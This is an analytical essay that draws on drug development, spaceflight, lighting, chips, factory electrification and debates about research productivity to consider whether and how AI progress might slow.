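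Better discovery could still save a lot of money by reducing failures. If 20% of drugs succeeded instead of 10%, the trial costs behind each approved drug would roughly halve. Cheap sequencing has begun to help in this way. Drugs that act on a mechanism supported by genetic evidence are about two to three times as likely to succeed, according to The Century of Biology.

### The partial recovery since 2010

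The decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010, as Ringel and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). Drawing on their work, Scannell describes a modest uptick, which he credits partly to genetics. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can identify the patients who share it and build laboratory tests that predict well. These methods have helped much less with common diseases that involve many genes.

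Drug approvals have increased. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* gives averages of 25 new drugs a year in 2000–2010, 34 in 2011–2017 and about 50 in 2018–2024, followed by 46 in 2025. But spending rose too, and each new drug now suits fewer patients, partly because companies focus more on rare diseases. The number of new drugs therefore overstates the recovery in what medicine can do for the average patient.

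Scannell says in his interview with Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010. If Eroom's law had continued, the number would have fallen by more than two thirds by 2025. The Century of Biology cites Scannell for its claim that the law has steadily continued, but his own account is the better source.

Estimates of cost per drug vary too much with method to settle the matter. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* gives $2.8 billion, while Manfouo and Seifert (2025), in *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval*, cite an average of about $6.7 billion for 2020. The Century of Biology reports a range from $161 million to $4.54 billion, depending mainly on whether the estimate includes failures and the cost of tying up capital for years.

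The sixty-year trend ended within a few years of its discovery. Extrapolating Eroom's law in 2012 would have underestimated later progress, but it would also have been far too optimistic to expect cheap genome sequencing to produce many cheap drugs.

### From Sputnik to the Moon, and the end of Apollo

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 and the first person in space, Yuri Gagarin, in April 1961. A few weeks later, President Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed there in July 1969, less than twelve years after Sputnik. That September, a group advising President Nixon proposed sending people to Mars as early as the 1980s. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and no one has gone to Mars.

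Progress in spaceflight slowed mainly because the US government cut its funding. Apollo employed around 400,000 people at its peak, and NASA received about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966. That share fell to about 1% a decade later and has been less than 0.5% in recent years. NASA's budget had already begun to fall before the first Moon landing. Kennedy's goal was to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union did, and once NASA was close to achieving it, Congress had much less reason to keep spending.

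This slowdown differs from the one in drug development, where effort kept rising but each dollar produced less. In the equation from the first section, the drop in effort would have slowed NASA's progress even if research productivity had stayed the same. Withdrawing effort can also do lasting damage. NASA closed the production line for the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and its specialists moved to other work. In the growth model, technology never gets worse, but for about half a century after 1972 NASA could not have sent anyone to the Moon without first building a new rocket.

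### Launch costs and the rocket equation

Access to space stayed expensive for decades. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, estimated in 2018 that the cost of launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit averaged about $18,500 between 1970 and 2000, with little improvement. On the Space Shuttle it was about $54,500. SpaceX's Falcon 9, at its advertised price and full capacity, brought this down to about $2,700, roughly a twentieth of the Shuttle figure. The comparison is rough because the Falcon 9 figure is a price and the Shuttle figure is a cost.

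Reusable rockets explain only part of this. The Shuttle was largely reusable, and NASA had hoped to fly it dozens of times a year, but it averaged fewer than five because it needed so much work between flights. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, says that refurbishing its heat shield took nine months (Cardenas and Donaldson, 2025, *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight*). Falcon 9 was cheap before it was reused. In 2013, two years before first landing a Falcon 9 booster, SpaceX advertised a price that works out at about $4,300 per kilogram. Much of the early saving came from cheaper design and manufacturing. Reuse then helped reduce costs further and made frequent launches possible, with 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025 by the count in IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*.

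Physics limits what a rocket can do, but it did not keep launch costs high. The rocket equation gives the change in speed that a rocket can achieve:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with full tanks / mass with empty tanks)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Methane engines such as Starship's expel gas at about 3.5 kilometres per second. A single-stage rocket would therefore need to be about 15 times as heavy with full tanks as with empty ones, and over 200 times as heavy to reach twice the speed. Engineers reduce the problem by dropping empty stages on the way up, but most of a rocket is still fuel. Starship weighs about 5,000 tonnes at launch and is meant to carry a little over 100 tonnes into orbit, or about 2%, according to figures in Profile's *SpaceX не выполнила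 "двойной захват" ускорителя и корабля в 15-м пуске Starship* (2026).

The only other way to go faster is to raise the exhaust speed, which is limited by the energy in chemical fuels. Engineers were already close to that limit in the 1960s. The Space Shuttle's hydrogen engines had an exhaust speed only about 7% higher than those in the Saturn V's upper stages. Launch costs had more room to fall, because fuel accounts for around 1% or less of the price of a Falcon 9 launch. Most of the cost of a launch used to come from building a complicated machine and throwing it away, which no law of physics requires. A forecaster who reasoned from the limit on chemical fuels would have been right to predict that exhaust speed would stagnate, but wrong to predict the same for cost per kilogram.

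### Starship and Artemis at the end of 2026

Starship is SpaceX's attempt to build a fully reusable rocket. It reached a stable orbit for the first time in September 2026. On its next test flight, in mid-November, mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the upper stage as it returned from orbit, which nobody had done before. The booster failed to return to the tower and exploded at sea. CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket after fiery plunge* points out that SpaceX still has to show that the system is reliable enough for astronauts and that it can refuel a Starship in orbit.

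Because of the rocket equation, the upper stage uses most of its fuel to reach orbit and must refuel before continuing to the Moon. SpaceX has suggested that each lunar mission might take "10-ish" launches, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II on Track, But NASA Awaits Starship Milestones for Artemis III* (2025).

Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, depends on this work. In April 2026, Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon, two years later than NASA had once planned. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026), NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 to build a lunar lander with a target launch date of 2024. Neither SpaceX's lander nor a second one from Blue Origin was ready, and in February 2026 NASA changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a docking test in Earth orbit. NASA (2026) now plans that test for 2027 and a landing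 for 2028. Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) reports that outside experts doubt that date and that China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030.

A landing in 2028 would come eleven years after Artemis formally began in 2017, compared with eight years from Kennedy's request to the first Apollo landing. Artemis is slower partly because it has less money and partly because it tests more slowly. NASA flew five crewed Apollo missions in the nine months up to and including the first landing, but let more than three years pass between Artemis I and Artemis II. Discover's *Major Changes to NASA’s Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, attributes the success of 1969 partly to frequent flights of standardised vehicles and wants to return to that approach. SpaceX learns from failures that NASA could not risk with a crew on board.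 It flew Starship 15 times between 2023 and November 2026 and lost several vehicles.

### Which of these causes could slow AI

Progress in medicine and spaceflight slowed for four main reasons: one-time gains ran out, testing became slower and more expensive, physical limits constrained some kinds of performance, and the government scaled back its effort in spaceflight. All four could affect AI, but the signs of each would differ.

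Progress on AI benchmarks can appear to slow for the same reason as progress on infant mortality, because there is less room to improve as errors or deaths approach zero. A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a test has halved its errors and gained 20 points. The next halving gains 10 points and the one after that only 5, so progress appears to slow even when the error rate keeps halving at the same pace. Researchers can check for this by switching to a harder test. If scores rise quickly again on the new test, the apparent slowdown came from the limit of the old one.

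Some gains in AI can happen only once. Chips can do more calculations per second when they store each number in fewer bits. Moving from 32 bits to 4 cut the bits per number by a factor of eight, but only two more halvings are possible before reaching a single bit. A forecaster who extrapolated total computing speed without separating out this gain would overestimate future speed. One sign of such a limit is that one source of improvement stops while the others continue, as happened when growth in life expectancy at birth slowed but survival after 65 improved.

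Testing could become a bottleneck too. AI researchers usually try new ideas on small models because training a large one is expensive. Like mice in drug research, small models are useful only to the extent that they predict what will happen at full size. If they became less reliable, running more of these experiments would help little, and researchers would have to spend more of their computing power on full-scale tests. Outsiders could recognise this by longer delays between an idea and its use in a finished model, and by more methods that work in small models but fail in large ones. A serious accident could also lead governments to require long safety trials, as thalidomide did for drugs. This would slow the release of new models, and also research if the rules covered models that companies use internally.

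Physical limits are harder to apply to AI. Rocket engineers could calculate the maximum exhaust speed from chemistry and see how close they were to it. Nobody has derived a comparable limit for how capable an AI system can be or how efficiently it can learn. AI hardware does face limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat chips give off, which would stall chip performance despite rising research effort. But a limit on one measure can leave plenty of room for improvement on another, as it did with launch costs.

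Withdrawn effort would be the easiest cause to recognise, because spending would fall before progress slowed, while each researcher might achieve as much as before. Unlike Apollo, AI companies spend money to earn more of it and have no single goal after which they would stop. They are more like drug companies, which raised their research budgets for decades even as each dollar yielded less. Drug companies could do this because their profits were growing, and AI companies can likewise raise spending only while they can pay for it. As long as effort keeps rising, it could hide a decline from any of the other three causes, just as drug approvals held steady until 2010 while the cost of each one rose sharply. If spending then levelled off, AI progress would slow, much as the lens makers' progress did after their hiring freeze.

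## Electricity and electronics: how growth was sustained

Drug companies had to spend more and more to keep approvals steady. Lighting and computing improved for much longer, partly because research spending rose and partly because engineers could switch to another way of making light or doing arithmetic when one neared its limits.

### The price of light

Light is easy to compare across centuries because a lumen, the unit of visible light, is the same from a candle as from a bulb. In a 1994 paper, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how long people in different periods had to work for light. According to Human Progress, a website that summarises his figures, 1,000 lumen-hours took 58 hours of labour in the Palaeolithic, mostly spent gathering wood. A 60-watt bulb gives that much light in about 70 minutes. The Tampa Bay Times reports that sixty hours of work provided the equivalent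 of 88 minutes of a modern bulb's light in Babylon around 1750 BC, about ten hours at the time of the American Revolution, and more than fifty years by the end of the twentieth century. The light provided by the same amount of work therefore increased roughly sevenfold over the first 3,500 years and more than 40,000-fold over the next two centuries.

Rising wages explain part of the later gain. Fouquet and Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services* separates the growth in income from the fall in the price of light in the United Kingdom. By 2000, light cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price, while income per person had grown 15-fold. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 45,000-fold, close to Nordhaus's figure. The price alone fell by about 4% a year over those two centuries, halving about every 17 years.

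No single technology could have sustained this growth. The table uses figures from Human Progress to show how much light each technology produced from a given amount of energy.

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti (whale wax) candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town-gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
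| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

Light-emitting diode (LED) bulbs now commonly produce about 100 lumens per watt, and the best exceed 200. Cheaper fuel also lowered the price of light, which depends on both the energy and the device, as Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* explains. George Washington calculated that burning one spermaceti candle for five hours a night would cost him £8 a year, which BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* converts to well over $1,000 today. Gas and kerosene became cheaper sources of light than such candles decades before electricity did.

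### S-curves and successors

The filament bulb's history looks very different from the long trend. Its efficiency rose slowly at first, roughly tripled between 1900 and 1920 as tungsten filaments replaced carbon ones, and then rose very little for sixty years. A hotter filament turns more of its energy into light, but tungsten evaporates faster as it heats up and melts at about 3,400 °C. At any temperature it can withstand, most of the energy escapes as heat.

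This pattern of slow, then fast, then slow improvement is called an S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which

yearly percentage growth = *k* × (1 − *P*/*L*)

*P* is the current performance, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the initial growth rate. If *k* is 20%, a technology grows almost 20% a year when it is far below its ceiling, 10% when it is halfway there and 2% when it reaches nine tenths of the ceiling.

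Early data are almost no help in estimating a technology's performance ceiling. Suppose a technology has reached a performance of 5. With a ceiling of 100 it would be growing at 19% a year, and with a ceiling of 1,000 at 19.9%. Ordinary measurement error would hide the difference, even though performance could still grow twentyfold in the first case and two hundredfold in the second. Forecasters usually have to work out the ceiling from physics, as engineers could for tungsten.

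A long exponential trend can consist of successive S-curves. If each new method has a performance ceiling ten times higher than the last and replaces it after thirty years, performance grows tenfold every thirty years, or about 8% a year on average. If the next method takes sixty years to arrive, the average over that period falls to about 4%. Extrapolating the long trend therefore means assuming that new methods will keep arriving about as often as before, with gains about as large.

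In lighting, new technologies appeared well before the old ones had stopped improving. Gas lighting had one of its greatest improvements after Edison introduced his bulb. According to Optics & Photonics News, Carl Auer von Welsbach found in 1882 that certain rare-earth elements glow brilliantly when heated, and used them to make a mantle that fitted over a gas flame. The mantle kept gas competitive for decades. New methods also tend to start out worse than old ones. The first visible LED, in 1962, gave off a dim red light suitable only for indicators, and white LEDs became possible only after a bright blue one was developed in the early 1990s.

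Lighting is a favourable example, however, because new technologies did arrive to replace the old ones. Jets raised the speed of passenger aircraft from around 500 to around 900 kilometres per hour in the late 1950s, and airliners fly no faster today. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was too expensive to become the standard, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

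### From valves to parallel chips

The first electronic computers used valves, glass tubes in which a heated filament releases electrons and a small voltage controls their flow. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 of them and used around 150 kilowatts. Valves were bulky, hot and prone to burning out. The transistor, which Bell Labs demonstrated in 1947, does the same job inside a crystal, without a filament. Workers still had to wire transistors together one at a time, which became the next obstacle as circuits grew. The integrated circuit, developed in 1958 and 1959, removed this obstacle by forming the transistors and their connections on a single piece of material.

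New methods can raise the rate of progress as well as sustain it, as these successors did. Nordhaus later compiled a record of computing power going back to manual calculation and found a major break around the Second World War, after which progress was much faster.

Once engineers had integrated circuits, they could improve them for decades by shrinking the transistors, though this took the growing research effort described earlier. Smaller transistors were also faster, and for a long time they produced no more heat per square millimetre. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses is proportional to

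capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30%, so that it takes up half the area. Its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) falls by 30%, they can lower the voltage by 30%, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Power is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage times the switching speed, so each transistor uses about half as much power (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4). A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors and run 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter.

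This rule broke down around 2006 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor is a switch, and one designed for a lower voltage leaks more current when off. Each tenth of a volt cut from the voltage at which it turns on increases the leak at least tenfold. With the voltage stuck near one volt, the same shrinkage means each transistor uses as much power as before in half the space, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

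Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, levelled off as a result. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 5,000 times as fast. The fastest desktop processors now run at around 6 gigahertz. If the earlier pace had continued, they would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024.

Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Lowering both voltage and frequency by 20% cuts a processor's power use almost in half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Two such processors use about as much power as the original one and together do 1.6 times the work, if the work can be split between them. But as the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967, if 5% of a program has to run in sequence, adding processors can't make it more than 20 times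 as fast.

Neural networks suit parallel chips unusually well because most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip can calculate many of the entries at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, already worked this way. In a post written after GPT-4's release in 2023, a writer called Brian describes how Nvidia's CUDA software made GPUs easier to program for other purposes from 2007, and how Google followed in 2016 with chips designed specifically for machine learning. He credits most of the progress in machine-learning hardware to such specialisation and little to smaller transistors. The two are hard to separate, since a chip with thousands of small processors needs billions of transistors, but he is right that transistor density alone would have been a poor guide to that progress.

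### How fast AI chips are improving

Epoch AI estimates that the performance an average dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300, sold from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is about 200 times as powerful. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times higher, which is also growth of roughly 49% a year.

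Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so the figure leaves out the one-time gain from using shorter numbers. The figure is also based on the chips' theoretical peak speed, which real programs don't reach.

Progress within this period was very uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, a pace that would take about twelve years to double it. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Extrapolating from either stretch alone would have produced a badly wrong forecast. Performance per dollar also depends on profit margins as well as technology. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average chip bought in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include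 a large profit margin.

Transistors can't keep shrinking forever. In the most advanced ones, the silicon channel that carries the current is about five nanometres thick, or roughly twenty atoms, and the insulating layer between it and the control electrode is thinner still. Names such as "2-nanometre" are marketing labels, not measurements. Removing heat and moving data between chips and memory are already difficult. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, but ordinary chips use so much more than this that practical problems are likely to limit them first. Designers have responded by stacking chips and joining several in one package, which helps even when transistors barely shrink.

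### The electric motor and the rebuilt factory

Electricity is also the standard example of a long delay between when a technology works and when it affects the economy. Edison had a practical bulb in 1879, and power stations followed within a few years. But in 1899, according to David (1990), only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50%. David wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos everywhere but no sign of their effect in the productivity statistics.

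In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. History News Network explains that owners stacked several floors around the engine and placed machines according to how much power they needed rather than the order of the work. When owners first installed electricity, they often replaced the engine but kept the shafts, and productivity hardly changed. Many later gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually gave each machine its own. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, argues that the energy saved by this change mattered less than the extra output firms got from the same capital and labour. Without heavy shafts overhead, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one department without shutting down the rest.

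Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to get these benefits. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Over that decade, the electric share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Besides the motor, David and Wright credit lower rates from regional power companies and changes in how firms hired and managed workers. Firms made those changes in response to real wages that were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. The end of mass immigration had helped push wages up.

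*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020, revised 2024) challenges the idea that reorganising factories caused most of the delay. It compares industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, in American counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant and in those farther away. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so only nearby factories got it cheaply. By 1900, having a hydroelectric plant nearby had raised labour productivity in power-intensive industries by 4% relative to the others, and by 1920 the gain was about 11%. Firms near the plants also changed their machinery and mix of workers within about ten years. When the study ignores location and compares only industries nationwide, the gains don't appear until 1930, much as in the older studies.

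Their comparison would be misleading if hydroelectric plants were built where power-intensive industries were about to grow anyway. They find no sign that such industries were already ahead in 1880 in the counties that got plants, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, finds that North Carolina factories that electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity relative to those that did not, although better-run factories may also have electrified sooner. This evidence suggests that many factories could adapt fairly quickly once power was cheap. David and Wright also consider cheaper electricity important, so the disagreement is mainly over how much of the delay each cause explains.

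Under either explanation, the delay is weak evidence of when the motor became good enough. A textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, ran successfully on electric motors from 1894, some 25 years before the national productivity surge, so dating the motor's capability from productivity statistics would have put it a generation too late. Productivity statistics also can't show how quickly AI capability is growing. The forty years between power stations and the 1920s are some evidence of how long employers might take to use a new AI skill, but no reason to expect AI systems to take forty years to learn one. The supply problem that held up electricity should be smaller for AI, though, because AI reaches most offices over internet connections they already have.

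### Whether AI has successors of its own

Until about 2024, AI companies improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, popularized a second approach. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let the model reason at length before it answers.

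Brian's post predates this second approach. He cites an estimate from the analysts SemiAnalysis that a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, would cost about $300 million to train, and one with ten trillion about $30 billion. At the current rate of improvement, AI chips would take eleven to twelve years to make up that hundredfold difference. Brian accepted that growth in one area can make up for a slowdown in another, but he thought continued acceleration unlikely. He concluded that the methods behind AI progress had mostly stagnated or would probably do so within ten years, and that economic forecasts should assume capabilities close to those of the time. The ten years aren't over, but the advice has already failed, since METR has measured a time horizon of about twelve hours for a model released in early 2026.

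AI therefore fits the pattern so far, but a single change of method is weak evidence of a trend. The next change is also less certain than it was in lighting, for two reasons. Reasoning models start as ordinary language models, so weaknesses in the language model can limit the reasoning model, whereas LEDs did not inherit the weaknesses of candles. Both kinds of model also depend on computing power, so a shortage of chips or electricity would slow every current way of improving AI at once, whereas gas and electric lighting used different equipment and often different fuels.

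A disappointing year would be weak evidence that AI had run out of successor methods, because AI chips improved very slowly for eighteen months just before their fastest growth. It would be much more worrying if capability at a fixed cost of training and use stopped improving for several generations of models, on tests that still left plenty of room for higher scores, because progress would then depend entirely on higher spending. Even that would only show that the known methods were exhausted, as filament bulbs were by 1920.

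The best place to look for a successor is among methods that are still worse than the current ones. LEDs were used as indicator lights long before they took over general lighting, and GPUs rendered video games long before they became the main hardware for AI. If no experimental AI method were improving faster than the established ones as researchers added computing power, there would be little reason to expect the long trend to continue after today's methods reach their limits. But AI companies publish little about unfinished work, so outsiders could easily conclude that no such method exists when it has only been kept secret.

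## Whether the easy discoveries have run out

Lighting and computing kept improving because engineers kept finding new methods. Some economists think discoveries this large are becoming rare across the economy because people have already made the most valuable inventions, each of which could be made only once.

### Inventions that could happen only once

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, makes the fullest case that the easy discoveries have run out in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). In 1870, most American households carried their own water, heated with wood or coal and travelled no faster than a horse or a train. By 1970, nearly all households had running water, electricity, a refrigerator and a telephone, most had a car, and jets crossed the country in about five hours. Gordon argues that these changes can't be repeated. Better taps improve a house far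 less than running water did, and once medicine had prevented most infant deaths, few were left to prevent.

His main evidence is total factor productivity. He estimates that it grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.57% a year from 1970 to 1994. Growth rose to 1.03% a year from 1994 to 2004, when offices and shops adopted computers and the internet, then fell to 0.40% a year from 2004 to 2014. Productivity takes 37 years to double at 1.89% a year and about 174 years at 0.40%.

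Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, had reached a similar view in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), which popularised the phrase "low-hanging fruit" for easy gains. He notes that the income of the median American family more than doubled between 1947 and 1973, but rose by only about 22% over the next 31 years. Two of the easy gains he describes have little to do with research. Settlers had cheap land, and schools could educate millions of able children who would once have left early. The share of young Americans finishing high school rose from about 6% in 1900 to well over half by 1960, and it can't rise tenfold again. Cowen didn't claim that easy gains were gone for good, and his subtitle says that America "will (eventually) feel better".

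These figures are better evidence about living standards than about research. Productivity rises when firms adopt an invention, which can take a long time, as it did with electric motors. Much of the growth between 1920 and 1970 came from inventions of the late nineteenth century, so we can't infer from the slowdown after 1970 when inventors began to find less. Gordon could also be right about the value of the great inventions even if researchers today were as productive as ever, because a brilliant new discovery may change daily life less than plumbing did.

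### New instruments and new fields

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks the metaphor of low-hanging fruit overlooks how better tools bring harder discoveries within reach. Scientists use technology to build instruments, which reveal things nobody could have looked for before, and some of those discoveries lead to better technology. In January 1610, Galileo pointed an improved telescope at Jupiter and found four moons within days. Someone in 1600 who forecast astronomy's progress from what was left to discover with the naked eye would have badly underestimated it. Sharper microscopes later helped Pasteur and Koch show that germs cause disease.

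Mokyr is right that exhaustion in an old field is weak evidence about fields nobody has opened yet, but the economy-wide record already includes new fields. Molecular biology, semiconductors and software all grew up after the 1930s, and Bloom and colleagues still found a steep fall in research productivity across the American economy. New fields have not been large or frequent enough to offset the growing research effort needed for progress in old ones. A better instrument also helps only if researchers were held back by not having it. Genome sequencing, for example, became vastly cheaper without a similar fall in the cost of developing new drugs.

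### Has growth already peaked?

The writer Magnus Vinding extends the argument to the world economy and AI. He measures history in doublings of total output instead of years. By one set of estimates, the world economy doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, and was growing faster at the end than at the beginning. Vinding finds the same for every run of three doublings before 1960. Since then output has doubled about three more times, but growth has fallen from over 5% a year in the 1960s to around 3% in the 2010s.

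Vinding infers that growth rates may have peaked in the mid-twentieth century. This matters because some forecasters expect AI to start a new and much faster era of growth, as farming and industry did, and cite the long acceleration of past growth as support. He adds that computers have beaten people at arithmetic and memory for decades without raising growth, and that some key technologies, such as electric motors, already work at around 90% efficiency. He calls each observation weak evidence but finds them fairly compelling together.

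One critic replied that at every point in history, progress looks like taking the easiest ideas. An observer two thousand years ago could have credited recent growth to farming, cities and trade, noticed that nobody could invent these again, and predicted a slowdown. Growth sped up anyway, because more and more people were looking for ideas.

In the growth model, long-run growth equals r times the growth rate of research effort, so growth can accelerate while ideas get harder to find, as long as effort grows faster and faster. For most of history it did, because better technology fed more people and more people had more ideas. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and was about 1.2% in the 2010s. That decline alone accounts for roughly a third of the fall in economic growth. Some of the post-war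 boom also came from rebuilding and catching up, which would have faded anyway.

Vinding answered that extra research effort no longer makes up for discoveries getting harder, since American productivity growth has drifted down even as the number of researchers has risen. This is his best point. At the economy's r of about 0.3, returning to Gordon's 1.89% a year would require research effort to grow by 6.3% a year, doubling every eleven years, which no human population can sustain for long. He is less convincing on physical limits, because many technologies are still far from theirs. A heat pump that keeps a house 10°C warmer than the air outside could in theory deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, but real ones deliver around four.

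The record since 1960 is strong evidence against a growth explosion driven by human researchers, but much weaker evidence against one driven by AI. Companies can add AI researchers by building data centres, without waiting for people to be born and educated, though Vinding expects that these researchers would face other bottlenecks.

### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Productivity figures measure discovery only indirectly. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, tried to measure it directly by scoring about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with the CD index. The index assumes that when a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it and stop citing the papers it built on, and that when it only adds to earlier work, they will cite both.

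For each paper, the index counts three groups of works published in the next five years:

CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If 6 later works cite only the paper, 2 cite both and 12 cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. Scores range from −1 to 1.

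Average scores fell steeply in every major field, and those for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. Park and colleagues thought a shortage of easy discoveries was an unlikely cause, because the decline looked so similar in fields of very different ages. They linked it instead to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. Many commentators nonetheless took the decline as proof that the easy discoveries were gone.

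Errors in the data may explain most of the decline. A paper with no references has no *B* and no *R*, so if anyone cites it, its score is exactly 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers (about 4% of those in the main database) and 142,362 patents with this score. Nobody had noticed them because a bug in the plotting software dropped the highest values from the charts, although the averages still included them.

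Most of these works did have references, but the databases had failed to record them. Holst and colleagues checked random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a perfect score and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents cited earlier work in the original document. Such gaps are more common in older records, and that alone can produce a decline in the average score. Suppose 10% of one year's papers have no recorded references, and so score 1, while the rest average zero. The year's average is then 0.10. If better record-keeping later cuts the share to 2%, the average falls by 80%, even though scientists are doing the same kind of work.

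When Holst and colleagues removed the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also repeated the original study's test of shuffling the citations at random while keeping the number each work makes and receives. The shuffled data showed nearly the same decline as the real data. This weakens the original study's evidence for a decline, because random citations contain no information about which discoveries displaced which.

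*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding with a regression that allows for works without recorded references. Papers still became less disruptive, but their score on the index fell by only about 0.013 between the start of the data and 1969. Having no recorded references raised a paper's score by 0.69, more than fifty times as much. Park and colleagues also found that papers and patents used a less varied and less novel vocabulary over time. Missing references can't explain that change, though scientists may settle on common terms and still discover new things.

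There has therefore probably been some decline, particularly in patents, but not a dramatic one. Even an accurate index would measure how a discovery relates to earlier work, not how much it is worth. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons has a negative score, though it was part of the work for which Kohn won a Nobel prize. The studies of chips, crops and drugs are much stronger evidence that research is getting harder.

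### What "running out of ideas" can mean

People who say that ideas are running out often run together three different claims.

One argument that the easy discoveries have run out is that ideas are finite. They may be, since there are only so many chemical elements and presumably only so many laws of physics, but a finite supply can still be enormous. There are 161,700 ways to choose three components from a hundred, and about 1.3 million ways to choose three from two hundred. Nearly all of these combinations are useless, but nobody knows how many good ones remain, so a forecaster can't use finiteness to predict when discoveries will run out.

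Another claim is that new ideas within a field take more research effort to find as the field advances. Bloom and colleagues found this in nearly every case they measured. Progress could still continue for centuries, as long as research effort keeps growing or new fields keep opening.

The claim that matters most for AI is that the remaining ideas are hard for humans in particular to find. A mathematician or chemist reads slowly, masters one or two specialities, works for about forty years and has good reason to avoid problems that might waste ten of them. A discovery could therefore stay out of reach for decades even if it needed only methods that somebody already knew. If this explains much of the rising cost of research, a different kind of searcher, such as AI, should find a great deal in fields that people have studied for a long time. In 2026, mathematics became the first field in which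 anyone could test this prediction.

### AI and open problems in mathematics

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Both facts point to limits of the people searching, since most of them expected the wrong answer and few experts in one branch know the other well. Mathematicians then used related techniques to settle further problems, as Mokyr would expect of a new instrument.

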